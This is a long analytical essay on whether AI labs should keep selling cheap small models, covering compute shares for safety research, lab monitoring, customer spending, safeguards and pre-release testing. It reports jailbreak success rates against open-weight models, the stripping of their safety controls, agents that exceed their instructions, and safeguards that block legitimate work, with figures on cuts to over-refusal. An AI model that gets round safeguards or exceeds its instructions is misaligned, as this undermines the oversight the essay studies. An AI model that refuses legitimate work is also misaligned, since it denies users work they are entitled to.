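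The same chips make much more difference to safety research than to capability research because safety starts from a much smaller share. An extra 4.5 percentage points of computing power would nearly double a 5% safety share but increase a 50% capability share by less than a tenth. In this model, using those chips for capability research would end the takeoff period only about two weeks sooner, and the main drawback would be the safety research the lab forgoes.

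Because small models need few chips, the example may well exaggerate how much compute a lab would free by dropping a cheap tier, though labs do not publish compute figures for each model. Some customers would also move to the lab's larger models. If enough did, the lab could end up using more compute on customers than before, leaving less for capability and safety research.

A lab whose compute doubles every six months adds 4.5% in less than two weeks. Gan calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute grew at about this rate between mid-2025 and mid-2026, although spending is not the same as physical capacity. For a lab growing that fast, how it divides its new chips would soon matter far more than what it does with the chips that a cheap model had used.

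### Anthropic's accounts

Gan also estimates from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% in the later period therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

This estimate helps to explain the 85% margin that Palazzolo took from the filing. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The 27% that went to serving paying customers would be about $2.4 billion, or 15% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Parekh gives for the same six months. That leaves a margin of 85%, so the published margin seems to leave out the cost of serving free users.

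Since 73% is above the 64% mark, Gan concludes that extra compute for safety at Anthropic should come from capability research rather than from customers "who are already rationed". The conclusion is tentative, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and capability research alone could be below 64%. It also may not apply to OpenAI, which, by the estimates Gan cites, put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025.

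Still, the accounts weaken the argument for dropping cheap models to free compute for safety. Serving paying customers on every model accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending. If the cheapest tier used a tenth of that, as in the example above, dropping it would free less than 3% of the total. A lab that wanted much more compute for safety could get more of it from research and development.

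None of this shows how much compute Anthropic already devotes to safety. The 73% combines safety research with capability research and several other uses. The phrase "a single, fungible pool" means that the company can move compute freely between uses, but it does not specify how the compute is divided. Anthropic says in the filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Outside estimates do not provide a figure for safety either. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates research and development from inference but has no category for safety.

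Anthropic has published a separate estimate of the share of compute used for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers 13 to 20 July. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

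That 6% is a share of research and development compute, not of all compute. In Gan's baseline, safety gets 5% of all compute, or about 9% of the compute used for capability and safety research combined. If 6% is typical of Anthropic, the baseline somewhat overstates safety's share, which would be about 3.3% of all compute using the baseline's research total. However, a single week is weak evidence, because one large training run could change the percentage without any change in safety work.

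The share of compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same publication, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A safety team could have all the chips it can use but too few people. The estimate may also miss safeguards that run alongside customers' requests, since the compute these safeguards use could count as inference.

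Safety monitoring can be a large workload. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time system handled more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. Small models can make checking on this scale cheaper, even if the lab no longer sells them.

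Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and track measures such as these. If the evaluators could see how staff label each computing job, they could check the 6% figure and find out whether it changes after a product decision. The figure covers only one week, so it cannot show whether retiring a small model has ever given Anthropic's safety researchers more compute.

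### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety turned out badly. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised amount. Some of the researchers moved to other teams at the company, so OpenAI's safety research continued.

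The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a lab's total compute doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% at the start would be 1.25% after four years. OpenAI published no schedule and no regular account of what the team received, so outsiders were unlikely to notice a shortfall until people left and spoke about it.

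OpenAI did not say which other use would give up the chips. Gan uses a model to try to answer this question, which a lab cannot avoid when compute is scarce. Nothing in the known history suggests that OpenAI's cheap models were the reason safety researchers did not get the compute they were promised. But since even an explicit public promise did not secure it, the history does suggest that compute freed by a product decision would not reliably reach them.

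### Proposals for minimum shares

Most later commitments give no figures. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for monitoring of their models, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan notes that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require frontier labs to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside customers and to safety research. In its example, the minimums are 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that some safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research's share of compute from 50% to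 an effective 10% would slow that research to about 45% of its previous pace.

Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it divides its computing power. They would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work contributes to both, so the proposal would require labs to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

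The group acknowledges that labs may avoid using their real production code in safety experiments if they have to publish it, which could make the research less relevant to the models they sell. It would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs wasted it, and raise the minimum towards 25% once the arrangement worked. Even the lower figure might require a change at Anthropic, if the July estimate is typical.

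The AI Futures Project also sees a problem with fixed shares, which gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI could help with safety research. Gan's results favour spending on safety early. Much of the disagreement depends on how far stronger models would improve safety research. In Gan's calibration, the productivity of safety research would have to rise more than threefold during the takeoff period before it could make sense to shift safety spending, relative to customers' compute, towards the end of that period.

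Requiring labs to reserve at least 70% of their computing power for customers could also affect which models they sell. Anthropic's paying customers used well under half that share in early 2026, so the company would probably have to serve far more outside demand. Selling cheap models in bulk would be one way to do that, which would give a lab a regulatory reason to keep them. But if demand for its flagship models were enough to fill the quota, the lab could meet the rule without selling small models.

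## What customers pay for, and where they go when prices are high

In the summer of 2026, businesses adopted Anthropic's flagship more slowly than its earlier top models. That bears on two arguments that assume the flagship brings in much of a lab's revenue. One is the worry that a lab without cheap models could not afford to delay its flagship, and the other is the hope that customers who pay a high price for a flagship fund the safety work behind it.

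### What Anthropic's customers bought

The most detailed public figures come from Ramp, a payments company that collects spending data from about 70,000 businesses. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after the newspaper article it discusses, gives Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. The totals for each class are sums of those figures.

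| Class | Share of spending on each model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Fable 5: 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Opus | Opus 4.8: 28.0%, Opus 4.6: 6.9%, Opus 5: 3.5%, Opus 4.7: 1.7%, Opus 4.5: 0.7% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6: 8.3%, Sonnet 5: 3.6%, Sonnet 4.5: 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5: 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Not listed | | 37.0% |

Businesses spent more than three times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable, Anthropic's flagship. The newspaper article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reported in late August that Fable's share had levelled off at about 11%. Analysts and investors told Hammond this was mainly because Fable was expensive and older models could do most business work. Opus 5, at half the price, had already overtaken Fable.

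Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, which owns a stake in Anthropic, expects the most powerful models to become showcases. If he is right, delaying a flagship would reduce a lab's revenue less than the worry about dependence suggests. But in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable soon after its launch, and Hammond reports that this was the main reason revenue growth weakened that month. Growth recovered after Fable returned on 1 July.

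Expensive models as a group bring in most of the money. Fable and Opus together accounted for more than three quarters of the spending that the breakdown assigns to a particular model, while Haiku accounted for about 1%. Since the price cut in October, customers would have to use about ten times as many Haiku tokens for it to bring in the same amount as before.

But revenue understates how much customers use a small model. Haiku 4.5 cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5 and brought in an eighth as much revenue. If customers used the two models in similar ways, Haiku processed about 25% more tokens than Fable 5.

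More than a third of the spending in Ramp's data has no listed model, perhaps because some subscriptions cover several models. The data come from businesses that use Ramp, and may miss much of what Anthropic sells through cloud marketplaces. July was also unusual, because Fable had just returned and Opus 5 was on sale for eight days of the month.

A model can sell well while the company has no profit to spend on safety. Outsiders do not know what Fable costs to run, so they cannot calculate its margin. For Anthropic as a whole, Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which leaves out some costs. Fortune reported in November, from a later filing, that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

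In the short term, Anthropic does not need that profit. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as showing that it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. If its safety teams lacked chips or staff in late 2026, poor sales of one model were probably not the reason. Sales matter more over several years, because investors supplied most of that money expecting revenue to keep growing.

### Tsoy's model of paying for safety

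Even a lab with plenty of money needs a reason to spend it on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines whether customers can provide that reason.

In Tsoy's economic model, one lab sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, which sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost of the mistake, through fines or a damaged reputation, and the lab bears none of it directly. The lab and the firms make their decisions in this order:

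1. The lab decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the lab over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

Here a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the additional cost of mistakes at the baseline level of safety training, n is the effective amount of safety training data relative to the baseline, and β measures how quickly mistakes become rarer as the data grow. Suppose a is $1, b is 10 cents and β is 1/2. The unit cost is $1.10 at the baseline. A hundred times as much data lowers it to $1.01, and another hundredfold increase lowers it only to $1.001.

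The total n combines the lab's training data with the firm's own, but each of the lab's examples counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's task. Each firm has a target for the total, beyond which more training would cost more than it saves. If the lab does more, the firm does less, so the total stays at the target until the lab's contribution alone exceeds it. Up to that point, the lab's safety spending saves its customers money without making their products safer.

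The lab benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, and it may invest too little because it collects only part of the gain. Suppose better training would cost the lab $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten firms. If bargaining gives the lab half of that $10 million gain, it collects $5 million and does not do the training. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the lab to do it, but each one bargains alone, after the lab has decided.

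Competition between the firms affects their own investment differently, generally leading them to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agency counts that business as a gain, but much of it only moves from one firm to another. This effect is limited, because having more competitors also leaves each firm with less profit and less reason to invest.

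In Tsoy's model, the lab invests more when firms pay a fixed fee and get inference at cost than when the lab profits on each token. A charge on every token raises a firm's costs relative to its rivals', which limits how much the lab can collect from it. If OpenAI and Anthropic charge well above cost, Tsoy's result suggests that moving business customers from subscriptions to usage-based pricing weakened the labs' incentive to invest in safety.

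Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors, whose frequency falls predictably as training data increase. This is a major restriction because even if customers pay enough to make a model reliable, they may pay far too little for the safety work that concerns catastrophes. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers because it would otherwise pay for the mistakes. It has little reason to pay for protection against someone stealing the lab's most powerful model, or against another customer using that model to make a weapon. A catastrophe could also harm people who never bought anything from the lab, and cost more than any firm could pay.

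Tsoy's analysis includes only one AI model, so any conclusion about cheap and expensive tiers is an inference. The lab's investment rises with the number of client firms, because one round of safety training benefits all of them. A lab that dropped its cheap model would lose firms that could not afford the flagship, leaving fewer customers to share the cost of training methods used across its product line. Judging by Ramp's figures, the effect would be small, since the return depends on how much those firms pay. Customers of an expensive tier, such as law firms and hospitals, probably lose more from each mistake, which corresponds to a higher b and gives both them and the lab more reason to invest. Concentrating on the flagship could therefore increase spending on the reliability those customers want, but not necessarily on any other kind of safety.

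### When safeguards cost sales

Anthropic's share filing was a chance to present safety to investors as something worth paying for. Mowshowitz reads the filing as mostly treating alignment as an ordinary problem, with Anthropic trying to sound like a normal business and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic claims less about safety than its reputation would suggest, which fits a market in which customers pay for reliability. Some of its other safety measures seem to have driven customers away.

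Data retention affects which supplier businesses choose, because those with confidential documents have good reason to prefer one that keeps no records. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that data retention rules had hampered Fable's adoption, and Hammond attributes those rules to the Trump administration. If the government did impose them, Anthropic could not simply drop them to win customers back, and regulation was partly responsible for the lost sales.

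Anthropic introduced privacy protections for businesses with Fable 5.1 in early September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the company says these can be equivalent to keeping no data while still letting it act against malicious use. If this is true, Anthropic reduced the commercial cost of monitoring without giving up the monitoring. To check this, an outsider would need to know how much misuse Anthropic's staff detected before and after the change. The conditions for Fable 5.2 show that the company still retains some data.

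Customers also objected to safeguards that interrupted legitimate work. When a safeguard on Fable intervenes, the user gets a more restricted response. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 would have 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

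These percentages do not show whether the safeguards became weaker, more precise, or both. Suppose they used to intervene 1,000 times a day, 100 times for dangerous requests and 900 times for harmless ones. An 85% cut leaves 150 interventions. If these include all 100 dangerous requests, protection has not fallen. If they include only 60, the safeguards are more precise, because 40% of interventions are justified instead of 10%, but they miss 40 dangerous requests a day that they used to catch. Judging protection therefore requires knowing what share of dangerous requests the safeguards still catch.

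There is some evidence that protection against hacking held up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of a Chinese competitor, reports that simple techniques for getting around safeguards failed against the safeguarded Claude models when tried four weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. But Anthropic ran this test itself, and it covered cyberattacks, whereas the larger cut in interventions was in biology and medicine.

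Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would refine them, so it had planned to reduce them somewhat before Fable's sales disappointed. It still had a commercial motive, and Axios presents the September changes as an effort to keep customers. Better safeguards can help both safety and sales, so outsiders can't easily tell when a lab has given up some protection for sales.

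A competitor can also use complaints about safeguards to attract customers. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, shortly after the US government's restrictions on Fable. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, suggests that Z.ai was eager to exploit anger at Anthropic for silently applying safeguards to AI researchers. Those safeguards gave the researchers a reason other than price to consider an open-weight model.

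### Harvey leaves for an open-weight model

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, is the best-documented case of a customer that left partly because of high prices. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, which means it was spending $1.50 to provide its service for every dollar it earned. Its customers began using AI agents much more after an update in March, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year.

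In August, Harvey released its own model, Tenet, which it made by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Harvey had previously sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI is also one of Harvey's investors, and The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* says Tenet is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product. Constantin reports that Harvey's margin became positive again after it launched Tenet and made other changes in how it used AI, so Tenet may account for only part of the improvement.

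Price was one of Harvey's motives, and the threat of competition from its suppliers was another. *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Harvey was processing 13 trillion tokens a month, all bought from other companies. At Opus 5's list price in August, that many input tokens would cost $65 million, although discounts for reused text would lower the bill considerably. OpenAI had hired the founder of a contract-management company to lead its own legal business, and Anthropic had released a document-review tool for lawyers. Gabe Pereyra, one of Harvey's founders, described such suppliers as future competitors.

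A cheap small model would probably not have kept Harvey as a customer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model available, so Harvey was looking for a powerful model at a price it could control. Fireworks, which helped train Tenet, reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as the original Kimi K3 on a test of long legal assignments. Fireworks is a supplier describing its own work, but the result suggests that Harvey needed a very capable model. The case is better evidence about the prices of mid-range and flagship models than about the neglect of Haiku.

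Other companies are making similar moves. Decagon sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models, and Abridge is building a clinical model on open weights from the chip maker Nvidia. Even Ramp, the source of the spending data, is considering training its own model. Constantin adds that Anthropic showed investors a slide about this trend and reminded them that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. If other customers follow Harvey's example, the labs will keep the hardest work but lose much of the routine work, along with their ability to monitor it.

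Tsoy briefly considers open-weight models. Their availability lets firms bargain for lower fees, but it does not change how much the lab or the firms invest in safety as long as the firms stay with the lab. A firm that leaves loses the benefit of the lab's investment, and although it can do more safety training of its own, the total is generally lower than before. This result is theoretical and concerns ordinary errors. Harvey's extra training on legal work shows that a firm may put real effort into the quality it needs.

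### Safeguards on open-weight models

Besides making ordinary errors, open-weight models can be dangerous if misused. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in these areas.

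The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 somewhat more favorably than SaferAI did. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to attempts to hijack its agents or bypass its safeguards with prompts. The two results may differ because the groups chose different questions.

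This difference hardly matters to someone determined to misuse the model. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can remove the safety controls and retrain the model for a particular task. The developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

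Developers can still take precautions before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, only after two weeks of safety evaluation with approved security partners. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but it did not make the model hard to misuse. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, though it acknowledges that the model can help defenders.

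In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that Harvey used, to anyone who wanted it. To make the model safer, Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data. Users can switch off a rule about refusing requests more easily than they can restore missing knowledge, so this protection should last longer, although further training might undo it. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

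### Whether cheap models keep users under supervision

These findings support an argument for keeping cheap models on sale. A lab that serves a model itself can block requests, look for patterns of misuse, ban customers and correct faults for everyone at once. It loses these controls over customers who leave for an open-weight model because of its price. Supervision also depends on the number of requests rather than revenue, so a model like Haiku may matter much more for supervision than its 1% of spending suggests.

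The argument is weak for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has good reason to avoid a supervised model at any price. Most customers who leave because of the price, such as Harvey, have legitimate work. Some may still be supervised after they leave. Many companies pay a provider to run an open-weight model for them, and the provider can monitor its use. A company that runs its own model can also monitor its employees and customers, and may understand their work better than a lab would.

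The argument is stronger for accidents. A well-meaning company may give an AI agent access to its files and accounts without noticing that the agent sometimes exceeds its instructions. A lab that serves thousands of such companies can spot the pattern and correct the model, whereas a company running its own copy may see only one incident. These companies do care about price, so a cheap supervised model could keep them as customers. How much this helps depends on what the lab can see. If the lab promises to keep no records, it may still block a dangerous request, but it will find it harder to investigate a pattern afterwards.

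Anthropic had no model in the lowest price range between April and October 2026, which could provide a test of whether its prices drove customers away from supervised models. If they did, some customers should have switched to open-weight models during those months, and some might have returned when Haiku 5.5 came out. Billing data like Ramp's could show who stopped paying Anthropic, but would probably miss much of the use of downloaded models, which have no token price. Customers could also switch to OpenAI's Luna, which from the end of July cost a fifth as much as Haiku 4.5 for input. Those who did were still using a model that a lab could monitor and correct. If one lab neglects cheap models, supervision therefore falls only a little while its rivals sell good ones, but it would fall much more if all the leading labs gave them up.

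## Which models are tested before release, and how much

A lab that keeps selling a small, cheap model also has to test each new version before release. Dropping the model would free some testers and computing power to examine the flagship more closely. Labs' published safety documents suggest that the gain would be modest, because labs mostly test small models with tests they built for larger ones.

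### How labs choose the tests

Safety frameworks base testing on what a model can do, regardless of its price. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test for dangerous capabilities in every frontier model the company plans to release. They run these tests on incremental updates and distilled models only if those models' abilities have increased unexpectedly. This rule is slightly circular, since staff have to run some tests to discover an unexpected increase.

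Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In July, Anthropic had used a similar comparison to assess Opus 5, noting that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

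Cheaper models still get their own tests. Although Anthropic said Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, it tested the model's risks in several areas. Staff found that the alignment risk was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, which they could not have learned from a larger model's results.

Labs can take a shortcut when two products share the same parameters. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more computing power spent on each answer, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mostly relies on the ordinary version's results to judge both. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could change the risk or the safeguards needed.

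The shortcut is less reliable for a distilled model, which has its own parameters. A small model probably contains no more information about making weapons than the large model it was distilled from, so tests of the large model give a rough upper limit on that danger. They show much less about how the small model behaves, for example how easily a user can trick it or whether it cheats when a task is difficult.

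### What it costs to test one more model

Some of the work of testing does not depend on the number of models. A lab has to design the tests, build simulated computer systems for the models to work in, and find experts who can judge the answers. For each model, staff also have to run the tests, read the results, investigate anything odd, adjust the safeguards and write the system card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for those models, describes the cards for three earlier Anthropic releases as "very similar documents" and skips the parts that had hardly changed. The similarity suggests that Anthropic reuses much of its testing.

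Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab sells four models and spends 600 working days a year building and maintaining tests.

| Work | Working days |
|---|---|
| Building and maintaining tests | 600 |
| Testing the flagship | 200 |
| Testing two mid-range models | 240 |
| Testing the small model | 60 |
| Total | 1,100 |

Dropping the small model would save 60 days, or about 5% of the total. If the lab used all 60 days on the flagship, testing time for that model would rise by 30%, which could be a real improvement.

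But the testing time saved by dropping a small model may not be available when the flagship is being tested. Suppose 20 people have ten days to test the finished flagship before its launch. Adding 60 person-days of testing would require either six more qualified people during those ten days or a launch three days later, and the lab could delay the launch without dropping the small model. If the small model was due out in a different month, its testers could use the saved time to build better tests, but not to extend the flagship's testing period.

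The saving in computing power would be small. A set of tests that produced a billion output tokens would cost $40,000 at Fable 5.2's list price and $500 at Haiku 5.5's price for short prompts. Anthropic's own costs differ, but Haiku 5.5 is presumably far cheaper for it to run too.

### How Anthropic tested a flagship and a small model

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within six weeks of each other in autumn 2026, so differences in their testing probably reflect the models more than changes in company policy. The information on Fable and Opus comes from their system cards, and the information on Haiku, along with the hacking scores, comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

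| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 September | 22 September | 7 October |
| Hacking ability | With Mythos 5.1, the strongest Anthropic had released | Completed 67.6% of multi-stage challenges | Completed 3.3% of the same challenges |
| Safeguards against hacking | About as robust as those on Opus 5.5 | Same policy as for Opus 5 | Somewhat less restrictive than on other recent models |
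| Outside contribution | Testing by METR | Outside tests of its ability to do AI research | A benchmark built by Gray Swan |

METR is a nonprofit that studies how well AI models work on their own. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on Fable 5.1 were consistent with its own assessment. Haiku 5.5 seems to have had less attention from outside researchers. Its results include a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security startup, but using an outsider's benchmark is different from letting outsiders examine the model. If Anthropic did put less effort into outside testing of Haiku 5.5, that was sensible, because the model was much weaker at dangerous tasks. With its hacking safeguards switched off, Haiku 5.5 exploited known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to run its own code in only four of 410 attempts.

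Anthropic's own tests of Haiku 5.5 were broad. They covered weapons, extremism, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections, using both single questions and longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushed the model towards a harmful result. They also covered malicious requests to write code or operate a computer. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the malicious coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5.

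Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, a higher rate than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 acknowledges that, as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also helped with more legitimate security work than the other models did, so Anthropic may have accepted some compliance with malicious requests in exchange for fewer unnecessary refusals. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so a customer's experience could be different.

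The small model, Haiku 5.5, did worse than its predecessor in conversations about weapons when testers used it through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic also found remaining problems in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advised developers to add their own safeguards. This leaves some of the safety work to customers, and those who chose Haiku for its price may not want to pay for extra safeguards.

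### Three releases in sixteen days

Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 between 22 September and 7 October 2026, starting three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. If a long product line overstretches testers, these launches are a good place to look for signs of it.

Anthropic wrote system cards for Opus 5.5 and the two cheaper models, and dated the Opus card the day of the launch. Anthropic describes the Haiku card as containing new safety results in several categories. The company's short public summary of Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 2 October, four days after the launch, but this delay is minor because the summary condenses a longer document.

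The company also reused an existing Risk Report, dated August 2026, for Opus 5.5. Around the start of September, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and it set out its reasons in that report. Reusing the report saved work, but any mistake in it would affect several releases.

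The safeguards on Opus 5.5 provide the best hint of time pressure. Anthropic launched the model with what it called a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, while it was still trying to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters blocked. This was a safer way to release an unfinished safeguard than launching with weaker filters. But Anthropic had also started with conservative safeguards on Fable, when its releases were further apart, so the margin may reflect its usual practice rather than time pressure.

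In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did, but biological weapons better. Anthropic might have corrected these weaknesses with more time, or they might have been side effects of training that a few more weeks would not have fixed.

Launch dates are also a poor measure of testing time, because teams can test several models in parallel long before the first launch. Anthropic announced in September that Sonnet and Haiku would follow within weeks, so it had probably already begun testing them. An outsider would need to know when testers received the final version of each model, and what testing they left unfinished, to judge whether the crowded release schedule did harm. If the schedule did harm, Anthropic could space out its releases without dropping any models.

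### OpenAI's shorter tests and missing system card

The best-known report of rushed testing involved o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release said that testing had lasted six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

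Nothing in that account suggests that small models took up the testers' time. If competition was the cause, a shorter product line would not have removed it and might have made OpenAI more anxious to launch the flagship quickly.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, to developers without a system card, the usual account of a model's risks. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1, but these were much less detailed than a system card.

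By 2026, OpenAI had changed its practice for at least some of its faster models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model, the quick-answer counterpart of GPT-5.5, handles forbidden content, jailbreaks, hidden commands, mental health conversations and medical questions. OpenAI treated it as "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, the first Instant model to reach that level, and gave it corresponding safeguards. As faster models become more capable, a lab has less reason to exempt them from the tests it uses on its flagship.

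### Which models the law covers

Laws have also changed since GPT-4.1 came out. The main rules in Europe and the United States start from the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in operations (basic calculations). They do not mention the model's price or its place in a product line.

| Rule | Main threshold | Position of a distilled small model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | Covered if its own total is high enough, or if the European Commission designates it |
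| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Probably outside if the lab trained it separately with less computing |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Covered if its source was a frontier model and its own computing cost more than $5 million |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. It presumes a large effect on the European market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a popular small model could qualify. Labs can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

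Under the EU AI Act, distillation adds to a model's total training compute. The Act counts computing used to create synthetic training data, which would include the computing used to generate a flagship's answers for a small model to learn from. The Act does not list the computing used to train the flagship itself.

The Code also lets labs skip the independent outside evaluations it normally requires if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the newer model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. A small model released after a thoroughly tested flagship could often meet these conditions, so keeping it on sale in Europe may require little extra outside testing.

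California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe particular tests. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 cites the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53.

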